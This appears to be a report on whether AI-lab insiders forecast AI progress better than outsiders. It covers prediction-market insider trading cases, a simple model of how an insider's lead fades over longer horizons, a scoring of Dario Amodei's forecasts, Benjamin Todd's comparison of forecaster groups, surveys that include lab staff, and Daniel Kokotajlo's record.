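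This was the first such case against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the bets were not financial instruments under US law and that the data had no commercial value to Google (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). A soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*). The cases have continued to spread. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on the company's referrals in August, and *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over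 Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case at an accounting firm in September.

US law allows some trading on private information in these markets. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main federal rule generally covers people who obtain or use confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A lab employee normally has such a duty, but it is less clear that someone who overhears a launch date in a café does.

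The markets' own rules can go further. In March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). In June its rival Kalshi announced that it would ask traders in certain markets where they work. Its example was a market on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first (Chepkova, 2026, *Kalshi Moves to Screen Potential Insiders Before Trades Are Placed*). Kalshi also assesses whether a question concerns a new product or depends on a decision by one person or an opaque group (The Washington Times, 2026).

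Many questions about AI labs fit that description. For example, Anthropic's leaders could themselves have settled whether the company would pause AI training by the end of October 2026. On 10 October, Polymarket's prices implied a 40% chance that it would, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

If the new rules keep insiders out, outsiders will learn less from market prices about what labs are about to do. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, once praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But prices can fail to reflect private information even when insiders seem to be trading. Mitts and Ofir describe an account that first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news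 broke, when prices still implied a probability of only 17%.

### How fast the advantage should fade

No comparable record exists for horizons of months or years. The model below is this report's own illustration, not a published result, and its numbers depend on its assumptions.

Suppose that a single index measures AI progress. It rises by a steady $\mu$ points a month, plus or minus a random shock. The index $h$ months from now will then be

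$X_h = X_0 + \mu h + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_h$

Here $X_0$ is the current level and each $\varepsilon$ is one month's shock. The shocks are independent, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. Both forecasters know the trend, but the outsider knows none of the coming shocks. Good and bad months partly cancel out, so the outsider's typical error grows with the square root of the horizon and is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ at $h$ months.

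An insider who sees $L$ months ahead already knows the first $L$ months of shocks, which leaves a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{h-L}$. Dividing this by the outsider's error gives

$\dfrac{\text{insider's error}}{\text{outsider's error}} = \sqrt{1 - \dfrac{L}{h}}$

If the horizon is no longer than the lead, the insider simply knows the answer, like the employee who has seen the launch schedule.

The table assumes a lead of 2.5 months, which is Buck's guess at how far ahead of him a lab employee is, and a typical shock size of 1 point. Treating his guess as a delay on one index is a simplification. The last column is for a yes-or-no question on which the outsider can only answer 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

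| Horizon | Outsider's typical error | Insider's typical error | Reduction in error | Insider's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 points | 0.7 points | 59% | 0.09 |
| 6 months | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 24% | 0.18 |
| 12 months | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 24 months | 4.9 points | 4.6 points | 5% | 0.23 |
| 60 months | 7.7 points | 7.6 points | 2% | 0.24 |

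The insider's advantage is very large at three months and almost gone at five years. Beyond about a year, doubling the horizon roughly halves the percentage reduction in forecast error. An insider would have to see 26 months ahead to cut the error of a five-year forecast by a quarter.

When forecasting six months ahead, the insider has a 42% smaller error than an outsider who has no contacts and is four months behind. That advantage shrinks to 18% at twelve months and 3% at five years.

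The Brier scores assume that the shocks follow a bell curve and that the insider is calibrated. The insider's expected score is then

$\dfrac{1}{4} - \dfrac{\arcsin(L/h)}{2\pi}$

with the arcsine in radians. In the BIN model's terms, the insider's information is $L/h$, or 0.83 at three months and 0.04 at five years, compared with zero for the outsider.

Small differences in score are hard to detect. A study would need roughly 90 independent questions for the insider's advantage to reach twice its standard error at a horizon of twelve months, and more than 500 at five years. It could therefore easily find no difference between insiders and outsiders on long-range questions even if insiders were slightly better.

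Poor judgment can also cancel the advantage. If excitement at the office shifts an insider's forecasts up or down at random, typically by 1.6 points, the noise adds about as much to the insider's squared error as the 2.5-month lead removes. The insider then does no better than the outsider at any horizon.

A consistent error about the trend makes an insider's forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. At twelve months, overestimating progress by 0.17 points a month cancels the whole benefit of the head start. At five years, overestimating it by 0.03 points a month is enough. In long-range forecasts, an outsider who judges the trend slightly better should therefore beat an insider who knows much more about the present.

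### When nobody is sure of the trend

In reality, forecasters do not know how fast the trend is rising. If both are unsure of its slope by a typical $\tau$ points a month, their errors become

$\text{outsider: } \sqrt{\sigma^2 h + \tau^2 h^2}$

$\text{insider: } \sqrt{\sigma^2 (h-L) + \tau^2 (h-L)^2}$

An error in the estimated slope accumulates every month instead of partly cancelling out, as monthly shocks do. When uncertainty about the slope is much larger than uncertainty from monthly shocks, the ratio of the insider's error to the outsider's approaches $1 - L/h$. A 2.5-month lead then reduces the error by 83% at three months, 42% at six, 21% at twelve and 4% at sixty. The reduction is larger than before because the insider extrapolates the uncertain trend over a shorter period, but it still shrinks as the forecast horizon grows.

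These formulas assume that the insider's extra months reveal nothing about the slope, but an attentive insider would learn a little from them. If outsiders estimate the slope from 24 months of public results and the insider has 26.5 months, the insider's estimate is about 5% more precise. With both this and the monthly shocks included, the insider's error is 15% smaller than the outsiders' at twelve months and 7% smaller at sixty. Without the better slope estimate, it would be only 4% smaller at sixty months. Even a slightly better estimate of the slope can therefore matter more in the long run than knowing the current level.

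### Knowing the rate of progress

Some private information is mainly about the rate of progress. Employees learn where AI is now from an unreleased model's test score, but they may also learn how fast AI will improve if they see a new training method keep producing gains as the lab uses more computing power.

One hypothetical lab employee knows that an unreleased model is 3 points better than outsiders expect, but has no reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Another knows about a method that will raise the rate of progress from 1 point a month to 1.5. The table shows how far each fact would shift a forecast, alongside the outsider's typical error from monthly shocks alone.

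| Horizon | Model is 3 points better | Progress is 0.5 points a month faster | Error from monthly shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 12 months | 3 points | 6 points | 3.5 points |
| 60 months | 3 points | 30 points | 7.7 points |

Knowing the test score is more useful than knowing the training method for forecasts three months ahead, but less useful at twelve months, and it hardly matters at sixty. The 30-point figure is probably unrealistic, because few methods keep producing gains at the same rate for five years. But an insider who knew of a real change in the rate of improvement could have a lasting advantage in long-range forecasts, which a lead of a few months cannot provide.

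The second employee loses this advantage once the method becomes public, because outsiders can then take it into account in new forecasts. During the ten months or so when OpenAI kept o1's reasoning method secret, anyone there who understood its importance could have made better forecasts for several years ahead. Those forecasts would keep their advantage over the ones outsiders made before the method came out.

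Outsiders may also notice faster progress without knowing its cause, but this can take a long time. Suppose progress speeds up by 0.5 points a month and monthly shocks are typically 1 point. An average of 16 monthly changes is typically off by 0.25 points, so outsiders would need 16 months of scores before the increase was twice the typical error. They would learn of the change sooner from a paper published after ten months than from the scores alone.

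Insiders, too, have to estimate the effect of a new method. They may see it work on small models and wrongly assume that it will work as well on large ones, or expect a one-off improvement to repeat. Knowing about a failure can be as useful as knowing about a success. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned early about the limits of reinforcement learning. That knowledge would have lowered their forecasts for the next several model generations.

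The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 gave outsiders some information about the rate of progress. They may have reduced insiders' advantage in long-range forecasting more than an early look at a single new model would have. But a lab with a better method might not publish the curve that would reveal it.

### Jumps, acceleration and other complications

AI progress may come in large jumps rather than small monthly shocks. If jumps occur at random, on average once every two years, there is only about a 10% chance that one will fall within the 2.5 months the insider can see ahead. The model's average squared errors would still be correct, because they depend on the variance of the shocks and not on the shape of their distribution. But the benefit would be very uneven, because the insider would usually know only that no jump was imminent and would only occasionally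 know about a breakthrough that was about to make outsiders' forecasts wrong.

Insiders also can't see a jump until it happens inside their lab, and the breakthroughs of autumn 2026 shocked even researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Accelerating progress can make a fixed lead less useful for long-range forecasts. If the typical monthly shock doubles in size over a year, the months an insider can already see contain a smaller share of the year's uncertainty, so a 2.5-month lead reduces the twelve-month error by about 6% instead of 11%. But if the acceleration begins with AI speeding up research inside a lab, the staff may notice it first. This private information about the rate of progress could increase their long-range advantage.

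Most employees have inside information about only one lab, so the 11% figure is too low for some questions and too high for others. The employee in the earlier example is seven months ahead on one of three equally important labs and has no head start on the other two. If the labs' shocks are independent, the employee's error at twelve months is 35% smaller for their own lab, no smaller for either rival, and 10% smaller for the average of the three. Labs copy one another and buy similar chips, though, so what happens at one is some evidence about the rest. Questions about the best model at any lab are harder, because a rival's secret breakthrough could change the answer.

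Questions about society, such as whether AI will raise unemployment next year, depend on employers, laws and the wider economy as well as on AI progress. Suppose AI's abilities account for a fifth of the variance in an outsider's errors on such a question, and insiders know no more than outsiders about the rest. The 2.5-month lead then reduces the error by about 2% for forecasts twelve months ahead and 0.4% for forecasts five years ahead. Insiders might do better if they had private data on how customers use their products, though OpenAI's staff did not foresee ChatGPT's success despite knowing the technology.

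## How accurate have lab insiders been about AI progress?

A head start of a few months should help most with forecasts that resolve within the year, particularly those about the insider's own company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast close to this kind in March 2025, when he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That month Anthropic also gave a date for a much bigger change, AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to score the code forecast and assess progress toward the bigger change.

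### AI writing 90% of the code

The window for Amodei's forecast ran from June to September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", although programmers would still decide what a program should do and make the main design choices.

In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. A month earlier he had put the share at "70, 80, 90%".

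That month, Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Buck's, looked into the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He found that the share of code written by AI depended heavily on which code one counts. Merged code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase.

| Code counted | AI's share in October 2025, by Greenblatt's estimate |
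|---|---|
| Merged code, in a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| Merged code, across the whole company | About 50% |
| All code of any use, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |

Greenblatt judged that the forecast had not come true, because people who talk about how much code an engineer has written usually mean something like merged code. He guessed that it would come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

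Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, and may have reached that level earlier. Montoro (2026) pointed out in a Spanish-language news report, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, that Anthropic did not specify what counts as a contribution.

Amodei was right about the direction, since AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from about half to more than 90% in under a year. But he expected it to pass 90% within six months, and it took more than seven and at most eighteen. The range is wide because the prospectus gives the share for September, not the month in which it first passed 90%. For the same reason, we can't check Greenblatt's guess of nine to fifteen months.

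The scope of the forecast is also uncertain. Amodei spoke of "the code", which many listeners took to mean code in general. Greenblatt chose the charitable reading and scored it as a forecast about Anthropic alone. He thought it would look substantially worse as a forecast about all professional software engineering. Anthropic makes one of the main AI coding tools and can tell its engineers to use it, so the share of its code written by AI should be among the highest anywhere.

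That influence also complicates the comparison with outsiders, because a chief executive who forecasts such a figure is partly forecasting company policy. Greenblatt mentions that lab staff may use AI as much as possible to learn what it can do and to test their own product, which raises the share without making anyone much more productive.

Greenblatt also tried to put a number on the miss. If "three to six months" meant a median of about four and a half, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six months. It did not, so on that question his Brier score would be $(0.65 - 0)^2 = 0.42$, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Greenblatt uses a different scale, which compares the probabilities that two people gave to what happened. Amodei gave about 35% to a wait of more than six months. Someone who had given it 80% would beat him by

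$\log_2\left(\dfrac{0.80}{0.35}\right) \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$

where one bit means having given twice the probability to the actual outcome. Greenblatt thinks he would have won by a little over one bit. He had predicted at the time that Amodei would be wrong, but he worked out his own probabilities only afterwards, so this is a rough estimate by an interested party.

Amodei could find out Anthropic's share of AI-written code more easily than anyone outside the company, so lack of access doesn't explain his error. Even his statements about the current share were imprecise. An Anthropic employee made the same 90% claim at a conference, and Greenblatt considers it false. Greenblatt, a well-connected outsider who asked several employees and defined his terms, seems to have reached a better estimate than Amodei gave on stage. Amodei also had reasons to lean towards a high number, since it made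 his forecast look correct and Anthropic's product look good.

Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would have been a poor guide to how much faster engineers were working. Montoro reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody takes this to mean that they got 45 times as much done. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because it makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader doubted this, arguing that the gain should be at least fourfold if engineers kept to their usual standards for merged code.

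### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic made its other forecast in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. In a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compared the company's statements about when "powerful AI" would arrive and found that some were stronger than others.

| Statement | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Could be as early as 2026, but might take much longer |
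| Anthropic's submission to the White House (March 2025) | Could be as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission (March 2025) | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |

The first two statements are worded so loosely that almost no outcome would contradict them. Amodei made a firmer prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025. According to Gizmodo, he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% probability for early 2027.

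Amodei's essay defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and its developer can run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Greenblatt translated this into abilities that are easier to check. He wrote that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things by the start of July 2027.

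He gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. He explained why by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what would have to happen first.

| Date | What AI would be doing at a leading lab if Anthropic were right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Making research engineers 1.8 times as fast and completing most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Making them almost 3 times as fast and completing most two-week tasks |
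| September 2026 | Making them about 5 times as fast and completing most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected AI's capabilities in December 2026 to be closer to those in the row for March. His main evidence was the trend in AI's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Even if AI progress had matched Anthropic's schedule until June, he would have raised his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%.

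Progress was then faster than the trend he had relied on. In May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a level Greenblatt had not expected until December. He had already changed his mind by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to a little under 30%.

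Greenblatt's biggest mistake concerned software tasks whose results are easy to check and that need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it seemed to be about twenty times as long. When an AI system can easily write and run its own tests, it can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins a long project. He got what looked like three to twelve months' worth of useful work out of AI on each of two large software projects. He still found its judgment poor on less clearly defined research, and his median date for AI to contribute more than humans to AI research was early 2031.

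So the outsider who had called Anthropic's date very unlikely underestimated progress in the year in between, but his error does not show that the date was right. Anthropic estimated that Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing the company's new models, up from almost nothing in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), a Paraguayan news report from September. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 100% around January 2028. This calculation is crude, because progress could be faster if AI speeds up its own development, or slower if the last tasks are the hardest. Anthropic seems to expect faster progress. In early November it said that it was close to a threshold it calls drastically accelerated progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código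 de Anthropic* (2026).

AI has already met part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. One of his examples was proving unsolved theorems, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a very strong instance. But as of early December 2026, AI had not taken over all research and development at any publicly known lab. The forecast is still unresolved. "Late 2026" is nearly over, but Greenblatt's generous deadline is about seven months away.

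Amodei's forecast date for powerful AI seems to have moved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of his other statements are too vague to score. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, Ma (2026) quotes him in September as expecting AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, but nobody could say on a given date whether that had come true.

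If powerful AI does not arrive by July 2027, that will be only modest evidence against Anthropic's view of AI progress. Greenblatt reads Anthropic's forecast as a 50% chance that it arrives by then, and Greenblatt's own forecast is 6%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should put about 65% of their trust in Greenblatt if it doesn't arrive in time, and about 89% in Anthropic if it does. A bold forecaster who admitted to being unsure therefore gains much more trust when the forecast comes true than they lose when it fails.

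People at Anthropic disagreed about the date too. The only people Greenblatt knew of there who expected powerful AI so soon were Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, although he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later. In the autumn of 2025, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI shared an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028, but warned that the company might be quite wrong about the date. These insiders all had access to unreleased models and results, yet they evidently still disagreed about the next two or three years.

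### Todd's comparison of leaders, experts and superforecasters

Two forecasts are far too few to rank insiders against anyone. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

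His figures for most groups come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
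| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but his forecasts were still much too low. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given and two were far too slow. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now.

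Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. That was almost three decades too late, because AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Todd, writing before that proof, already counted an OpenAI result from September on another of the problems as meeting the standard. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

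Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 64% two years later. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months would predict only 12%.

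### How much can the ranking bear?

The panel asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, so Todd can compare those groups fairly. But Todd ranks company leaders by remarks they volunteered on subjects they chose, usually without a probability or a clear way to test whether they were right. For example, nobody knows what Amodei would have predicted about LiveCodeBench Pro in August 2025.

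How accurate insiders appear depends heavily on which remarks are included. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five of its twelve by August. It counted only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Musk's prediction, Amodei's about code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's older one that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

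All four predictions overestimated how fast AI would progress, and three came from the heads of AI companies. But the list is weak evidence that company leaders exaggerate badly, because the website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme, and judges near misses harshly. One hit in five is also compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The list is no better a sample than Todd's, but it does show that whether insiders were "only a little too optimistic" depends on whose remarks one counts.

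A short scoring period also makes optimists look better than they may be. Suppose that in March 2025 one person expects a breakthrough in six months and another expects it in ten years. If it happens in September 2026, the optimist's date was a year too early and the pessimist's was eight and a half years too late. If it hasn't happened by then, the optimist's measured error is only a year, though it may eventually reach ten, and the pessimist has no measured error yet. After eighteen months, a six-month forecast can be shown to be off by at most a year, whereas a pessimistic forecast can be shown to be off by decades.

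Todd's rule that developments forecast in six months may take up to eighteen could mean either that leaders' forecasts are typically up to a year too early or that their timelines should be multiplied by up to three. The difference matters for longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic's date for powerful AI was about 24 months away. Powerful AI should arrive by about March 2028 under the first reading, but could take until March 2031 under the second. Forecasts about the next six months cannot show which reading is right, because both allow up to eighteen months.

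All of the outcomes also come from one unusually fast period. Suppose AI normally improves by 1 point a month and a company leader always predicts 1.5. If progress happens to run at 1.4 for eighteen months, the leader will be more accurate on nearly every question than a forecaster who predicts 1, even without any special knowledge. In the BIN model's terms, a forecaster with an upward bias will look well informed whenever outcomes are also higher than usual.

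Asking more questions about the same period helps less than it seems to. If the errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much evidence as

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and AI revenue all depend partly on how good the best models are, so a correlation of that size would not be surprising.

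Todd's evidence is still good enough to reject the popular view that company leaders' forecasts were mere hype. If they were, AI progress in 2025 and 2026 should have fallen far short of them, and on the whole it didn't. His evidence that superforecasters underestimated progress on these questions is also fairly strong, since they gave numerical forecasts in advance. His ranking is weakest on the comparison that bears most directly on insiders.

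### Surveys that include lab staff

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the largest survey that includes people from frontier labs. Only 20 of the 339 experts (6%) in its first three surveys were from those labs, and that count includes staff of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

With so few lab staff, the panel could easily miss a real difference between them and the other experts. Suppose that experts' forecasts of a test score typically vary by 20 points from person to person. The gap between the average of 20 lab employees and the average of the other 319 experts would have a standard error of

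$20 \times \sqrt{\dfrac{1}{20} + \dfrac{1}{319}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$

so a gap of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. Knowing the result of an unreleased model might well shift a forecast by less than that.

The panel's later answers fit Todd's claim that most people had been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came out while the spring survey was still open, and it already covered about 84% of the rise the median expert had expected in the 80% time horizon by the end of the year.

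Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' study of AI's economic effects compared 27 respondents from the AI industry with four other groups, but people who work in the industry don't necessarily have access to a frontier lab. The study's forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so whatever the respondents knew in 2026 will be long out of date by the time anyone can score them.

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for 2025 from a survey with what AI had achieved by the end of that year. Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer.

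| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |

The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. These forecasts were much better than Todd's article suggests. The survey's median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, whereas Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. So it isn't true that "almost everyone" underestimated progress on every benchmark, and a crowd could get some of the answers right without company leaders' help. Epoch AI's medians pool all respondents, so they don't show how accurate any lab employees among them were.

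Forecasts for the same benchmark, FrontierMath, give some indication of how much private information can help. AI had scored only 2% until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 system had reached 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts made before and after the announcement. The median earlier forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 had exceeded it a year early. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. The earlier median turned out to be at least 16 points too low, and knowing o3's score, as OpenAI's staff already did, would have corrected much of that error.

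An OpenAI employee who took part in December 2024 could have known o3's FrontierMath score before the other respondents did. OpenAI had other advantages on this benchmark, since it had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions. But the advantage of knowing o3's score early ended the day it was announced. After that, outsiders could forecast the rest of 2025 equally well unless OpenAI's staff knew something else.

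### Did access make the difference?

Neither these surveys nor Todd's comparison separates the effect of seeing unreleased models from the effect of being the sort of person who works at a lab. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested in Fortune (2025) that the leaders are optimistic because people who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to take a job at a company that is spending heavily on them. They may have expected fast progress before seeing anything private, and events over the following eighteen months then happened to support their view.

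People without current access also made forecasts of rapid progress that held up well. Todd considers *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by a former OpenAI employee, one of the most accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People evidently didn't need current access to expect rapid progress, although it may still have helped.

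Access most plausibly helped lab staff predict whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, which Todd got wrong. They could see whether reinforcement learning was still improving unreleased models. Such evidence about the rate of progress would have stayed useful longer than their other private information. If Amodei had it in March 2025, it would help explain why he correctly expected a steep rise in the share of code written by AI when many others did not.

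There are two reasons to doubt that this advantage was large. First, Todd says he had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025 using public results, so any lead insiders had over him on this point lasted about nine months. Second, Amodei had good evidence that progress would stay fast, but he could not tell from it how fast. His forecast about code was too early even for his own company, where his information was best.

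Better evidence would have to come from probability forecasts that lab employees recorded before the event, on questions that outsiders also answered. The expert panel's records include some such forecasts, and its question about METR's time horizon resolves at the end of December 2026. The panel has so few lab employees that even a separate score for them would be a very rough estimate. It would also be weak evidence of how accurate chief executives are, because they see more than their staff do and have stronger reasons to sound confident in public.

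## What do people who left the labs show about access and expertise?

Employees who leave a frontier lab provide a rough test of how much their forecasts depended on access. They keep their domain expertise, their forecasting skill and most of their beliefs, but their private information goes out of date. If their accuracy came from access, their advantage over outsiders should shrink within months on questions about the latest models, and more slowly on questions about the rate of progress. An advantage that came from expertise or skill should last.

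The most useful evidence would be one person's dated forecasts from before, during and after a job at a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, has an unusually full record of them.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts before he had access

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about how AI might develop, in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT was released. He had not yet worked at a frontier lab. In the story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots, then train them to write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine several copies into "bureaucracies" in which the copies check one another's work. Reasoning models and AI agents now work in much the same way.

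*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. These grades are rough, because one person chose which sentences to count as predictions and judged them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. But some of the correct predictions were specific. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and xAI's Grok-2, trained that year, used about $3 \times 10^{25}$.

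He predicted technology better than society. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political worlds. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he conceded that he had overestimated the factories and was basically wrong about propaganda, although he is unsure how much propaganda goes unnoticed.

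Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. He had also extrapolated the growth in model size, and he could have done both without working at a lab. In the BIN model's terms, he seems to have had more information than most people because he noticed the public evidence that mattered.

Kokotajlo later recalled that his predictions had seemed less wild to lab staff than to everyone else. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him that the story seemed about right. They may have had private evidence for it, but he did not need their access to reach the same view. But some of his ideas could have come from these acquaintances, and those who disagreed may have been less likely to write to him.

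### What changed when he joined and left

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the story came out. The table compares his forecasts with those of Eli Lifland, an outside forecaster with an excellent record who later worked with him. It shows the year by which each gave a 50% chance of AGI, meaning roughly AI that is at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental work. (Kokotajlo defined some of his early forecasts differently.)

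| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's situation | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Before OpenAI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | Joining OpenAI | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | At OpenAI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | After leaving | 2027 | 2032 |
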